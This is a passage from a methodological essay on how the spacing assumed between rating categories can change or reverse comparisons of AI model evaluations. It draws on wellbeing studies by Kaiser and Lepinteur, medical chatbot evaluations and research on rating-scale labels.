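At a cost of 0.20, the ratio of B's gain to C's is lowest when the categories are numbered 1, 1.65, 2.31, 3.60 and 5, which gives gains of 0.25 for B and 0.23 for C. It is highest when they are numbered 1, 2.39, 3.69, 4.34 and 5, which gives gains of 0.35 and 0.17. B could therefore have improved slightly more than C or about twice as much, but both remain better than A throughout.

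Kaiser and Lepinteur treat 0.20 as a rough upper bound on the average departure from linear scale use among people rating their own lives in 11 categories. Within that bound, they found that the ratio between the effects of unemployment and income on life satisfaction was similarly unstable. The 0.20 benchmark is borrowed from those life ratings and may not suit five-category ratings of AI outputs. Evidence about the direction of the distortion would narrow the range of possible ratios more than a better estimate of its size would. For example, if raters stretch the upper steps of the scale, most of the ratios above 1.5 are ruled out.

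B and C gain equally over A exactly when their own averages are equal, because A's average cancels. A gain ratio of 1 therefore requires the same minimum departure from equal spacing as eliminating B's lead over C, which is 0.26. The claim that B improved more than C depends only on the sign of that lead, so it holds under any spacing with a departure below 0.26, but the claim that B improved 1.5 times as much as C is exactly true only for certain spacings.

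### When the smaller gain might be zero

The bounds hold only if no rescoring can reverse the sign of the denominator. Kaiser and Vendrik omitted this condition when they first published the result, and Kaiser and Lepinteur corrected the omission.

Suppose a developer starts with model A, then releases C as a first update and B as a second. With equal gaps between rating points, the first update gains 0.20 points and the second 0.10, so the first gain appears twice as large. But because neither B nor C dominates the other, different gaps could turn the second gain into a loss.

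| Numbers for the five categories | First update (A to C) | Second update (C to B) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 2 |
| 1, 1.6, 2.2, 3.6, 5 | 0.232 | 0.012 | 19 |
| 1, 1.5, 2, 3.5, 5 | 0.240 | −0.010 | −24 |

As the second gain falls toward zero, the ratio grows without limit, and when the gain drops just below zero, the ratio becomes a large negative number. The single-step ratios are 0.25, 0.5, −4 and −1.5, so the equal-gap ratio of 2 lies outside their range. Some of the weights are now negative, so the weighted average no longer has to lie between the ratios it averages.

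Sampling error can create the same problem even when the denominator seems safe. C's lead over A at the lowest step is only 0.02, with a standard error of about 0.016 at 1,000 ratings per model, so the true difference could easily be zero or negative. The upper bound of 5 depends entirely on this difference. The range at a cost of 0.20 is less fragile because it gives weight to all four steps.

### Choosing a cut-point

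Instead of averages, evaluators often report the share of outputs rated at or above some category. Renumbering the categories does not change these shares, but they depend on which category the evaluator chooses as the cutoff.

| Share rated | A | B | C | Better variant | Gain of B ÷ gain of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 85% | 95% | 87% | B | 5 |
| 3 or more | 65% | 77% | 69% | B | 3 |
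| 4 or more | 35% | 41% | 43% | C | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10% | 12% | 16% | C | 0.33 |

The last column repeats the ratios at the single steps because a share is an average in which every category below the line counts as 0 and every other category as 1. That numbering puts the scale's whole range into one gap and has a cost of 1. Replacing an average with a share therefore means assuming the most unequal gaps possible instead of equal ones.

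Counting the ratings above or below a cutoff is reasonable when the cutoff has a meaning of its own. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), a trial in Nairobi of an AI tool that checks clinicians' decisions, had physicians rate patient visits on five-point scales. It defined a rating of 1 or 2 as a clinically meaningful error and gave the physicians examples of every category. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) also used five-point ratings by clinicians but counted a 4 or 5 as positive. The first study therefore groups a 3 with the higher ratings, while the second groups it with the lower ones. Counting errors would favor B, with 23% against C's 31%, while counting positive ratings would favor C.

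The same conflict occurs in published data. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients rated answers to messages from people with cancer. For messages requesting patient education, the panel gave 2,364 completeness ratings to physicians' answers and the same number to a chatbot's.

| Completeness | Physicians | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
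| At least moderately complete | 84.3% | 94.8% |
| At least mostly complete | 32.9% | 32.0% |
| Fully complete | 11.2% | 5.8% |
| Average, categories numbered 1 to 5 | 3.26 | 3.31 |

The study found no significant difference in average completeness (*p* = .08), but the two sets of answers fell short in very different ways. The chatbot gave incomplete answers less often, while physicians were about twice as likely to give a fully complete one. The chatbot's small lead in the average disappears at a cost of 0.11, well within the range Kaiser and Lepinteur measured for life satisfaction.

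### Percentages and standardised differences

Percentage improvements depend on where the scale's numbering starts, as the first worked comparison showed. The starting number does not affect the ratio between two variants' percentages when they share a baseline, but when their baselines differ, it can change which percentage is larger. Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 5, one model rises from 2.0 to 2.2 and another from 4.0 to 4.45. The second has the larger percentage gain, 11% against 10%. If the same categories are numbered from 0 to 4, the first model gains 20% and the second 15%.

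Shares of outputs have a real zero, but a percentage change in a share still depends on what the evaluator counts. Korom and colleagues report that visits with the AI tool had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The percentage reduction was larger for diagnosis, but the tool prevented more treatment errors, about one in every 14 visits compared with one diagnostic error in every 18. These figures imply that clinicians without the tool made diagnostic errors in roughly 35% of visits and treatment errors in roughly 55%. The tool therefore raised the share of visits without an error by about 8% for diagnosis and about 16% for treatment. All of these comparisons favor the tool, as do those based on ratings by the language model GPT-4.1, but the order of the two effects also depended on the rater. In GPT-4.1's ratings, treatment errors fell by 22% and diagnostic errors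 by 19%.

A standardised difference is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, and is often used to combine studies that used different scales. Changing a scale's starting point or unit doesn't affect it, because the difference and the standard deviation change in the same proportion, but changing the gaps between scale points does. With equal gaps, A's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.20, so B's standardised gain is 0.25 and C's is 0.17. Under one of the two numberings with a cost of 0.20, B's gain is 0.21 and C's is 0.19. Under the other, B's is 0.28 and C's is 0.14.

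The ratio of the gains also depends on the choice of standard deviation. Dividing both gains by A's standard deviation leaves the ratio at 1.5. Researchers often divide each gain by the pooled standard deviation of the two groups they compare, and this raises the ratio to 1.64 because B's ratings are less spread out than C's. The increase reflects B's consistency, which may be worth rewarding but is separate from average quality.

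### One evaluation with several headlines

The widely cited *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In the study, ChatGPT answered 195 patient questions that physicians had already answered on a public forum. Three health professionals rated each answer for quality and empathy on five-category scales, without knowing who wrote it.

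The table shows their results in different forms. The percentages on a 0 to 4 scale, the standardised differences and the differences between shares are calculated from the published figures.

| Measure of the chatbot's advantage | Quality | Empathy | Larger for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | 0.87 points (4.13 v 3.26) | 1.50 points (3.65 v 2.15) | empathy |
| How far physicians' average is below the chatbot's, scale from 1 to 5 | 21% | 41% | empathy |
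| The same, scale from 0 to 4 | 28% | 57% | empathy |
| Standardised difference | 1.3 | 1.9 | empathy |
| Ratio of shares scoring 4 or more | 3.6 (78.5% v 22.1%) | 9.8 (45.1% v 4.6%) | empathy |
| Difference between those shares | 56 points | 41 points | quality |
| Ratio of physicians' share below 3 to the chatbot's | 10.6 (27.2% v 2.6%) | 5.4 (80.5% v 14.9%) | quality |
| Difference between those shares | 25 points | 66 points | empathy |

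The chatbot is ahead in all eight rows, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. Physicians' answers were 21% worse in quality by one measure and inadequate 10.6 times as often by another. The second ratio falls to 1.3 if we count adequate answers instead of inadequate ones, since 97.4% of the chatbot's answers scored at least 3, compared with 72.8% of the physicians'.

The shares in this study also partly depend on the spacing of the scale, because Ayers and colleagues averaged the three ratings of each answer before comparing the average with the cut-point. An answer with ratings of 3, 4 and 5 averages exactly 4 and counts as good, but it would fall below the cut-point if the gap between 4 and 5 were slightly smaller than the gap between 3 and 4. The article also describes empathy scores below 3 as "less than slightly empathetic", but a 2 on its scale means "slightly empathetic"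 and a 3 means "moderately empathetic".

Later work supports the direction of these results. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* replicated both findings with a large online sample. A meta-analysis, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found an average AI advantage in empathy of about 1.0 standard deviations, roughly half the 1.9 in the table. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because averages of three ratings vary less than single ratings and so produce larger standardised differences. For quality, the meta-analysis quotes shares of 78.5% and 22.1% and describes the gap as large. The averages from the same study, 4.13 and 3.26, would have made the gap seem smaller.

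### Differences between differences

Developers often want to know whether a change helped one model more than another. This compares two gains from different baselines, and statisticians call a difference between them an interaction. Suppose a training method moves 40% of a small model's ratings from 2 to 3 and 30% of a large model's ratings from 4 to 5. If the gaps between ratings are equal, the small model gains 0.40 and the large one 0.30. If the gap between 4 and 5 is a third larger than the gap between 2 and 3, the gains are equal. If it is larger still, the method helped the large model more. The smallest departure from equal gaps that removes the difference is only 0.06, on a measure that runs from 0 when all gaps are equal to 1 when a single gap covers the whole scale.

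Geoffrey Loftus raised this problem for memory experiments in *On interpretation of interactions* (1978). A measured quantity, such as the probability of recalling a word, need not rise in proportion to the quantity researchers want to study, such as the amount of information in memory. An interaction is removable if some order-preserving change of scale makes it disappear.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an example that they credit to Loftus. On a 100 km trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The two improvements are the same size when measured in speed but not when measured in time, and neither scale is wrong. They also show that the problem can arise even when results are not near the top or bottom of a scale, where researchers already tend to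 look for it. From surveys of psychologists, textbooks and articles, they conclude that psychologists were still largely unaware of the problem.

Interactions that cross over are not removable. If the small model is worse than the large one before training and better afterwards, it must have gained more, because

difference between the gains = small model's final lead + large model's initial lead

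and both terms on the right are positive. For ratings, this holds under every rescoring if the large model dominates before training and the small model dominates afterwards. An interaction is also safe if the method improves one model and harms the other, provided that both changes have fixed signs.

Category counts allow a sharper test than averages do. The test compares the two models' gains in the share of ratings above each step of the scale. If one model's gain is at least as large as the other's at every step and larger at one or more, no rescoring that keeps the categories in order can remove the interaction, even if the averages do not cross over.

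For example, the panel that rated answers to cancer patients also judged 1,893 answers each from physicians and the chatbot about medical decisions. Physicians led on completeness by 0.64 points for medical decisions but trailed by 0.05 for patient education. Their advantage was larger for medical decisions at every step of the rating scale, by 5.2, 33.8, 28.9 and 0.7 percentage points. The last difference is within sampling error, but the other three support the claim that the chatbot did relatively worse on medical decisions. That claim is better supported than any claim about who gave more complete answers on patient education.

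### Adding helpfulness to safety

Averaging a helpfulness rating and a safety rating into a combined score adds the assumption that one point of safety can make up for one point of helpfulness. Nothing in the ratings justifies this assumption, even if the points on each scale are evenly spaced.

Suppose a new version of a model gains 0.30 points in helpfulness and loses 0.20 in safety, both on scales from 1 to 5. The sum rises by 0.10. If the evaluator had linearly rescaled the same safety judgments to run from 0 to 10, the loss would be 0.50 and the sum would fall by 0.20. The change of unit reverses the sign of the sum, although it cannot reverse the sign of a difference on a single scale. Dividing each score by its standard deviation removes the dependence on units, but the relative weight of the two scores then depends on how much the scores vary across the chosen models and prompts.

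Evaluations of medical AI often combine scores in this way. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) averages six ratings, including clinical accuracy and empathy, into one score for overall quality, so losing a point for accuracy lowers the score by the same amount as losing a point for empathy. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026), which evaluates an assistant for maternal health, averages safety with correctness, completeness, relevance and clarity on scales from 0 to 4. An answer with a 0 for safety and a 4 for everything else would average 3.2. To guard against this, the study uses a rule for critical errors that overrides the average. Under this rule, the study rejected a response whose average was above the required threshold.

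Averaging ratings on a single harm scale also fixes how many milder harms count as much as one severe harm. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average treats one output rated 4 as equal to four outputs rated 1. *Ordinal data* (2025), a short essay on statistics, makes the same point with medical outcomes. A death is worse than a heart attack, but ranking two treatments may require deciding how many heart attacks are as bad as one death. The sizes of the gaps between categories on a harm scale therefore depend partly on values, so a study of how raters perceive the categories cannot settle them alone.

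If one model dominates another on both helpfulness and safety, its combined score is higher under any positive weights and any rescoring. Otherwise, an evaluator can report the two results separately and state the exchange rate at which they balance. In the example, the new version is better overall only if a point of safety is worth less than 1.5 points of helpfulness. That break-even rate is a ratio of two differences, so it changes with the spacing between points on either scale.

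## Experiments on how people space rating categories

How unevenly real raters space the rating categories determines whether B's lead over C in the three-model table holds and how much the ratio of their gains can change. Researchers have measured the gaps between categories for people rating their own lives, and the distances between the words used to grade picture and sound quality. No published study seems to have measured these gaps for people rating AI outputs, so evaluators have to use estimates from other settings.

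### Asking people to draw their own scale

Kaiser and Lepinteur ran the most direct experiment in April 2026, with 578 people in the US and 549 in the UK. Each person first rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They then saw a line with 0 and 10 fixed at its ends and a slider for each of the nine numbers in between. Kaiser and Lepinteur asked them to move the sliders until the distances matched how they had understood the scale when they answered. The final positions give ten gaps for each person, which can be used to calculate how far that person's spacing departs from equal spacing.

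The sliders started at random positions, because participants could have taken an evenly spaced start as a hint to space their answers evenly. But random positions have an average cost of about 0.3, so someone who leaves the sliders alone appears to use the scale very unevenly. Kaiser and Lepinteur therefore made participants spend at least 60 seconds on the task and warned anyone who tried to finish without moving a slider. As a comprehension check, participants first had to reproduce a pattern with a larger gap between 3 and 4 than between 7 and 8. Of the 1,127 participants, 883 passed both this check and a separate attention check.

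Two corrections followed. Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people with a cost below 0.1 whether they had meant the gaps to be equal, and set the cost to 0 for those who said yes. They also corrected for people who moved the sliders only part of the way, by assuming that

final position = (1 − λ) × intended position + λ × starting position

where λ is between 0 and 1 and is larger for people who made less effort. The starting positions are random, so they have no connection with what a person intended. If a person's final positions still tend to follow them, the strength of that tendency gives an estimate of λ.

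| People included | Correction | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,127 | none | 0.184 |
| 883 who passed both checks | none | 0.165 |
| 883 | cost of 0 for intended equal gaps | 0.149 |
| 883 | partial movement of sliders | 0.198 |
| 883 | both | 0.174 |

The last row is Kaiser and Lepinteur's preferred estimate, with a 95% interval from 0.161 to 0.187. It is slightly higher in the US (0.180) than in the UK (0.167), a difference that chance could explain. All the estimates in the column are between about 0.15 and 0.20, which they use as the plausible range for average scale use. Surprisingly, the correction for partial movement raises the estimate, even though random starting positions are more uneven than most people's answers. This is probably because nine sliders give only a rough estimate of λ, and errors in λ add unevenness.

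Kaiser and Lepinteur call this scale use "only mildly non-linear", but its cost of 0.174 is about the same as that of someone for whom five of the ten steps are three times as large as the other five.

The average also describes few individuals well. About 36% of participants said they wanted perfectly equal gaps, roughly another third had a cost below 0.2, and only a small minority exceeded 0.5. If the 36% count as 0, the other participants must average about 0.27. Education, ethnicity, age, income and other personal traits together explained less than 6% of the variation in cost, so an evaluator could not use them to find raters with even spacing.

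The slider task has limits that cannot be corrected afterward. Participants must report a spacing they may never have thought about, shortly after an exercise that required them to draw unequal gaps. They must also keep the categories in order. Barrington-Leigh (2026) argues that a substantial share of people simplify a 0 to 10 scale to 0, 5 and 10, so one person's 5 may stand for a better life than another's 6, and rescoring cannot fix this. Kaiser and Lepinteur found little sign of such misordering when they asked participants what exact value they would have given if they had not been limited to whole numbers. Most answers were within half a point of the original rating.

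### Checks with other methods

Kaiser and Lepinteur compared the slider result with three other ways of estimating the gaps, each of which depends on a different assumption.

In a UK survey from September 2024, researchers told a random subset of people to treat the life satisfaction scale as linear and gave the others no such instruction. Random assignment should make the two groups equally satisfied on average, so any difference in their answers reflects how they used the scale. Suppose 40% of the uninstructed group answer 6 or lower, and 40% of the instructed group, who can give decimals, answer 5.7 or lower. An uninstructed 6 then corresponds to 5.7 on a linear scale. Repeating this for every category gives the gaps between adjacent categories. The method assumes that people can follow the instruction. If some ignore it, the two groups' answers will be too similar and the estimated departure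 from linearity will be too small.

The second comparison uses a survey by Correa Mackliff, in which 508 people in the UK stated how large each gap between consecutive ratings seemed, from 0 to 1 up to 9 to 10. This approach assumes that people can judge the gaps consistently when they consider them one at a time.

The third uses quantities with a known true value. People rated how tall and how heavy they were from 0 to 10, then gave their actual height and weight. If people who choose 6 are on average 2 cm taller than people who choose 5, and people who choose 7 are 4 cm taller than people who choose 6, the gap between 6 and 7 is twice the gap between 5 and 6. People don't have to judge the gaps themselves, but the results apply to life satisfaction ratings only if people space categories the same way for every topic.

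| Method | People | Cost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliders | 883 | 0.174 | 0.161 to 0.187 |
| Instruction to use the scale linearly | 584 | 0.119 | 0.084 to 0.153 |
| Stated gaps | 508 | 0.124 | 0.116 to 0.132 |
| Height, 2024 | 1,147 | 0.137 | 0.101 to 0.179 |
| Height, 2026 | 976 | 0.140 | 0.103 to 0.188 |
| Weight, 2024 | 1,147 | 0.171 | 0.115 to 0.233 |
| Weight, 2026 | 976 | 0.235 | 0.180 to 0.294 |

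Every interval excludes 0, so none of the methods supports perfectly equal gaps. Most estimates are lower than the slider result. In a separate pilot survey of 128 people, the Happier Lives Institute, which studies wellbeing, also found tentative evidence that people use life satisfaction scales roughly linearly.

### Individual gaps and average gaps

The rows in the table measure two different things, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. For the sliders and the stated gaps, Kaiser and Lepinteur calculated a cost for each person and averaged them. For the other methods, they calculated one set of gaps for the whole sample, in which differences between individuals had already partly cancelled out.

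The average positions they report allow a like-for-like comparison. Averaged over all 1,127 people, the ten slider gaps range only from 0.80 to 1.12, with a loss of about 0.03. That figure may be too low because the sliders started at random positions, which average out to equal gaps, so sliders that people moved only partway would pull the average toward equality. The average stated gaps are more uneven, widening steadily from 0.72 at the bottom of the scale to 1.44 at the top, with a loss of about 0.08. The group-level estimates therefore run from 0.03 for the sliders to 0.24 for weight, a much wider spread than the table suggests.

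When comparing AI models, whether the average or individual figures are more relevant depends on the number of raters. If a large panel rates both models, the average gaps matter most, because one rater's wide gap between 3 and 4 offsets another's narrow one. With only three experts, these differences cancel out much less, so the individual figure of 0.15 to 0.20 is more appropriate. Even in a large panel they don't cancel out completely, because a rater who sees the top category as far above the rest will probably also choose it less often.

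The stated gaps suggest that people space the upper categories farther apart, but the average slider positions show no such trend. If the steps on a five-category scale widened in the same pattern as the stated gaps, the categories would have the values 1, 1.75, 2.61, 3.69 and 5. In the three-model table, B would still be ahead of C, but B's gain over the baseline would be 1.26 times C's instead of 1.5 times.

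### Verbal labels

Many evaluations label the categories with words, which may not be evenly spaced in meaning. *Rating the Rating Scales* reports a 1968 study in which Myers and Warner had a group of housewives place words and phrases on a 21-point scale. The average position was 2.08 for "extremely poor", 9.52 for "fair", 10.76 for "all right" and 19.40 for "excellent". A four-category scale made from these labels would have gaps of 7.44, 1.24 and 8.64, at a cost of 0.40. Without "all right", the gaps would be 7.44 and 9.88, and the cost would be 0.14. Scale designers can avoid the worst cases by choosing words whose measured positions are more evenly spaced.

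For decades, engineers who test television and audio equipment have studied how people space rating categories, because their standard quality scale uses five terms, from "excellent" to "bad". *Graphic Scaling of Qualitative Terms* (Jones and McManus, 1986) measured the perceived intervals between such terms in five areas of the United States and, in Italian, in Rome. The meanings of the words varied only slightly between places. Jones and McManus describe the intervals as "regular" but conclude that the scales are ordinal, and recommend other scales for measuring distances between pictures or sounds. Both statements can be true if "regular" means consistently patterned rather than equal.

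*The Validity of CCIR Quality Indicators Along a Graphical Scale* (1996) tested Dutch translations of the rating terms recommended by the CCIR, the international body that then set broadcasting standards. The terms label five sections of a line on the standard form. The study found that the translated terms did not divide the quality scale into equal intervals, and that people differed widely over where each term belonged. It called averaging the scores "highly questionable" and proposed an ordinal scale with ten terms for judging absolute quality.

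Zielinski, Brooks and Rumsey (2007), in *On the Use of Graphic Scales in Modern Listening Tests*, found that people used the scales almost linearly in three listening tests. They had expected the ratings to be distorted, because earlier studies had found that neighbouring labels are often unequally far apart in meaning, especially on the international quality scale.

Both findings can be correct because the tasks are different. People placing the word "fair" on a line can use only its meaning, but people rating a recording on a labelled line can also use the line itself, and may put a recording of middling quality halfway up without considering whether "fair" is the best word for it. Zielinski and colleagues suggest that listeners may ignore the labels in this way. Printed numbers could have a similar effect, since in older experiments cited by Kaiser and Lepinteur, people judged the sizes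 of numbers within a fixed range roughly linearly.

If so, the labels are a poor guide to what a score means. Zielinski (2016), in *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests (Part 2)*, advises researchers not to draw conclusions about quality from the word beside a score. If an AI model averages 4 on a scale where 4 is labelled "good", raters might not call its answers good. *Exploring Stimulus Spacing Bias in MUSHRA Listening Tests* (2025) found, with more than 120 untrained listeners, that the choice of items can matter even more than the labels.

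The listening tests used a continuous line, whereas AI evaluations often use separate buttons, sometimes labeled only with words. Survey research suggests that people normally pay more attention to words than to numbers or layout. Raters choosing between buttons marked "somewhat helpful" and "very helpful" have no line to guide them, so uneven gaps in meaning between the labels are more likely to affect their ratings.

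### Printed numbers

The numbers shown to raters can also change their answers. In *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991), 1,032 German adults rated how successful they had been in life, from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". Half, chosen at random, saw the eleven options numbered from 0 to 10, and the rest saw them numbered from −5 to +5.

| | Numbered 0 to 10 | Numbered −5 to +5 |
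|---|---|---|
| Lowest six options | 34% | 13% |
| Highest two options | 9% | 18% |
| Average, converted to 0 to 10 | 6.4 | 7.3 |

Schwarz and colleagues argue that 0 suggests an absence of success while −5 suggests outright failure, so the same words describe a worse life when paired with a negative number. The effect was no weaker when students rated their parents, which suggests that it doesn't come from reluctance to give oneself a negative score. In another experiment, students read that someone had rated their satisfaction with their health one step above the bottom of the scale. They guessed that this person had seen a doctor 2.2 times in the past month if the rating was −4, but 1.0 times if it was 1.

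Whether negative numbers on a scale raise or lower average ratings depends on the question. *Between two minds* (Bottoni and Aizpurua, 2025) analyses an experiment in which 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain rated the future impact of climate change from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". When asked about the impact on people in the world, 82% chose one of the lowest five options on a scale from −5 to +5, against 71% on a scale from 0 to 10. The negative numbers lowered average ratings by a small amount, 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Bottoni and Aizpurua suggest that people used them to express how serious they thought the problem was.

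Printing different numbers on a scale can change which category people pick. An evaluator therefore cannot subtract 2 from harm ratings given on a 0 to 4 scale to get the ratings people would have given on a −2 to +2 scale. The safest course is to show every rater the same numbers for every model.

The same choices affect ratings by AI models. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five language models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 different scales. Changing one feature of the scale, such as whether it included negative numbers, moved a text's score by about a tenth of the scale on average and moved about 20% of texts between the low, middle and high thirds. Toxicity scores changed the most, and detailed scoring instructions did not reduce the effect. These results are a reason not to compare automated harm scores from different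 scales, but they do not show how human raters behave.

### Applying the measurements to AI outputs

The range of 0.15 to 0.20 comes from a question about people's own lives, answered on an 11-category scale. People who rate AI outputs usually have fewer categories and judge text they didn't write, and they often follow written instructions. Each of these differences could change the gaps.

The number of categories affects the distortion from unequal gaps even if people's habits stay the same, and the direction of the change depends on why the gaps are unequal. If people stretch one end of the scale smoothly, moving from 11 categories to five increases the distortion by a factor of about 1.7, because each remaining step covers more of the stretch. The range of 0.15 to 0.20 would become 0.26 to 0.35, which would eliminate B's lead over C, since that lead disappears at 0.26. If people instead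 misplace each category by a small random distance, the errors matter less when categories are further apart, so the range would fall to about 0.09 to 0.13 and B would keep its lead.

The spacing between categories can also depend on the subject of the question. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) fitted a Rasch model, which places people and response categories on a common latent scale, to human answers to four-category questions about PCs and mobile devices. The width of a middle category is the distance between its two cutpoints, the points on the scale where a person is equally likely to choose that category or the neighbouring one. For PCs, the two middle categories had nearly equal widths (3.63 and 3.51). For mobile devices, the third category was more than twice as wide as the second (3.69 versus 1.53). This is evidence against the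 assumption that people use the same spacing for every topic, which the height and weight check depends on. Evaluators therefore should not assume that the gaps are the same for helpfulness and harm.

People may barely distinguish some categories. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) used a seven-point agreement scale and found that students did not distinguish "slightly disagree" from the categories next to it. In 18 of 20 questions, "slightly disagree" was never the most likely answer at any level of the trait being measured. The students were describing their own habits, but many AI evaluations use similar agreement scales, with statements such as "the response is helpful".

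The closest evidence for harm ratings comes from research on hate speech. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people rated on ten questions, nine with five response categories and one with three. The analysis had to merge categories on eight of the questions to make the scale work for human raters. The human ratings did not support a graded five-point scale for the severe harms of violence, genocide and dehumanisation, so those questions kept only two categories each.

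The same study found that raters can agree closely even when the rating categories work poorly. Nine language models rated the comments with the original categories, and their cutpoints for violence, genocide and dehumanisation were out of order, even though the models agreed well on violence (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement). An evaluation that reports only rater agreement could therefore miss problems with a harm scale.

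Measuring the gaps between rating categories for AI outputs would not be difficult. After rating a batch of answers, raters could place categories 2, 3 and 4 on a line with 1 and 5 at its ends, once for helpfulness and once for harm. Evaluators could also imitate the height and weight check by planting a known number of factual errors in each answer and calculating the average number of errors at each rating. This would avoid relying on raters' introspection, but it would measure the gaps in number of errors, and raters may reasonably treat one serious error as worse than three trivial ones.

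## Reanalyses of published results under other category spacings

When people rate their own lives, their spacing between categories departs from equal gaps by about 0.15 to 0.20 on the cost measure. Whether that is enough to overturn a finding depends on the data. Kaiser and Lepinteur tested this by rerunning the original regressions from fifteen years of wellbeing research in leading economics journals and searching for the rescoring closest to equal gaps that would change each result.

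### The WellBase database

Kaiser and Lepinteur searched the 30 highest-ranked economics journals for articles published from January 2010 to May 2025, using terms such as "life satisfaction" and "subjective well-being". An article qualified if it analysed data on individual people and used a rating of their life satisfaction or happiness as the outcome. Of the 472 articles they screened, 97 qualified, and 73 of those had usable data and code. Their database, WellBase, contains 1,610 regressions and 28,522 coefficients. Each coefficient estimates how ratings change with something such as income, unemployment or a new policy.

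About 81% of these coefficients belong to control variables, such as age or family size, that the original articles left out of their tables. Kaiser and Lepinteur therefore give separate results for the main estimates, which are those that an article discusses in its text and bases its conclusions on. About 58% of the coefficients come from scales with 10 or 11 categories and 41% from scales with four or five, which are closer to the scales in AI evaluations.

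For each coefficient, they first checked whether it had the same sign at every category boundary, because no rescoring can reverse it if so. If the signs differed, they calculated the smallest departure from equal category spacing that would reverse the coefficient. They also searched numerically for the highest and lowest *p*-values that any rescoring could produce.

This procedure picks the most damaging gaps for each coefficient separately, so its percentages are the share of results that could reverse, not the share that are wrong. Any single set of gaps would presumably reverse far fewer.

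### Signs

For about 60% of the coefficients in WellBase, some rescoring of the response categories can reverse the sign. The share falls to about 25% when rescorings are limited to 0.20 on a measure of unequal spacing based on the standard deviation of the gaps between categories. In the 2025 version of their analysis, Kaiser and Lepinteur set the limit at 0.15 and found a share of 18%. The choice of measure matters less than the limit. When they replaced the standard deviation with two other measures of inequality, and reset the limit for each using the same slider experiment, the shares were 28% and 30%.

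The main estimates are much more robust. Kaiser and Lepinteur report that plausible rescoring reverses virtually none of those that were significant at the 5% level. Their list of findings from the 27 articles that focus on wellbeing is slightly less reassuring. Apart from one article's comparison of US states, the list contains 87 coefficients that were significant at the 5% level. Rescoring can reverse 29 of them, nine at a cost below 0.20, or about one in ten of the 87. (Kaiser and Lepinteur's text puts 95% of the reversals above 0.20, but the costs in the list put only 20 of the 29 there.)

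The examples below come from that list, and all were significant at the 1% level.

| Finding | Lowest cost of a reversal |
|---|---|
| Life satisfaction is lower in the first year of widowhood | no reversal possible |
| It is still lower after five to six years of widowhood | 0.08 |
| Life satisfaction is lower in the first year of unemployment | no reversal possible |
| It is still lower after five to six years of unemployment | 0.29 |
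| The London Olympics raised life satisfaction | no reversal possible |
| Radiation from Chernobyl lowered life satisfaction | 0.96 |
| More educated people are more satisfied with life | 0.05 |

A statistically significant effect can still change sign when the spacing between response categories changes. The education finding was significant at the 1% level, but it reverses even when the gaps between categories are almost equal.

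The comparison of US states is the closest parallel to a leaderboard of AI models, because it ranks many groups by their average rating instead of testing one cause. Rescoring can reverse 44% of the differences between states. The departure from equal gaps needed to reverse a difference ranges from 0.01, which is almost none, to 0.98.

### Significance

A result can lose significance without changing sign, because the estimate only has to fall below about two standard errors. Plausible rescoring can remove the significance of roughly 85% of the main estimates with *p*-values between 0.01 and 0.05. About 95% of those with *p*-values below 0.001 stay significant at the 5% level under any rescoring.

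It is easier to create significance by rescoring than to remove it.

| Change in a main estimate | Any rescoring | Cost below 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant result becomes insignificant | 24% | 8% |
| Insignificant result becomes significant | 60% | 30% |

These changes arise only from the numbers attached to the categories, since the ratings stay the same, whereas ordinary false positives and false negatives arise from chance in who took part. As the second row shows, an analyst who tried many mild rescorings and reported the most favourable one could turn up to 30% of null results into significant ones. Anyone who plans to use unequal scores should therefore set them before seeing the ratings.

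### Relative magnitudes

Kaiser and Lepinteur tested the stability of effect ratios using nine studies that estimated the effects of both unemployment and household income. With equal gaps between response categories, unemployment lowered wellbeing by an average of 0.39 standard deviations, while a one-unit increase in the logarithm of income (multiplying income by about 2.7) raised it by 0.16.

Under plausible rescoring, the average ratio of the unemployment effect to the income effect ranges from −2 to −5. Economists use this ratio to estimate how much money would make up for losing a job. A person's income would have to be 7.4 times as high to compensate for unemployment if the ratio is −2, and 148 times as high if it is −5.

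Even this range may be too narrow. Kaiser and Lepinteur left out four regressions because rescoring could reverse the income effect in them, which leaves the ratio without limits. The estimates have also changed between versions of the paper, and the 2025 version gave a range from 0 to −10 despite its stricter limit on the cost.

A single large survey gives more stable ratios, though not precise ones. Kaiser and Lepinteur analysed how 1,233,716 Americans rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10 in Gallup surveys between 2008 and 2017.

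| Characteristic | Effect ÷ effect of log income, equal gaps | Range at a cost of up to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | −1.65 | −1.91 to −1.49 |
| Has a partner | 1.03 | 0.70 to 1.46 |
| Highly educated | 0.85 | 0.45 to 1.04 |
| Female | 0.71 | 0.44 to 1.14 |
| Has children | 0.13 | 0.11 to 0.16 |

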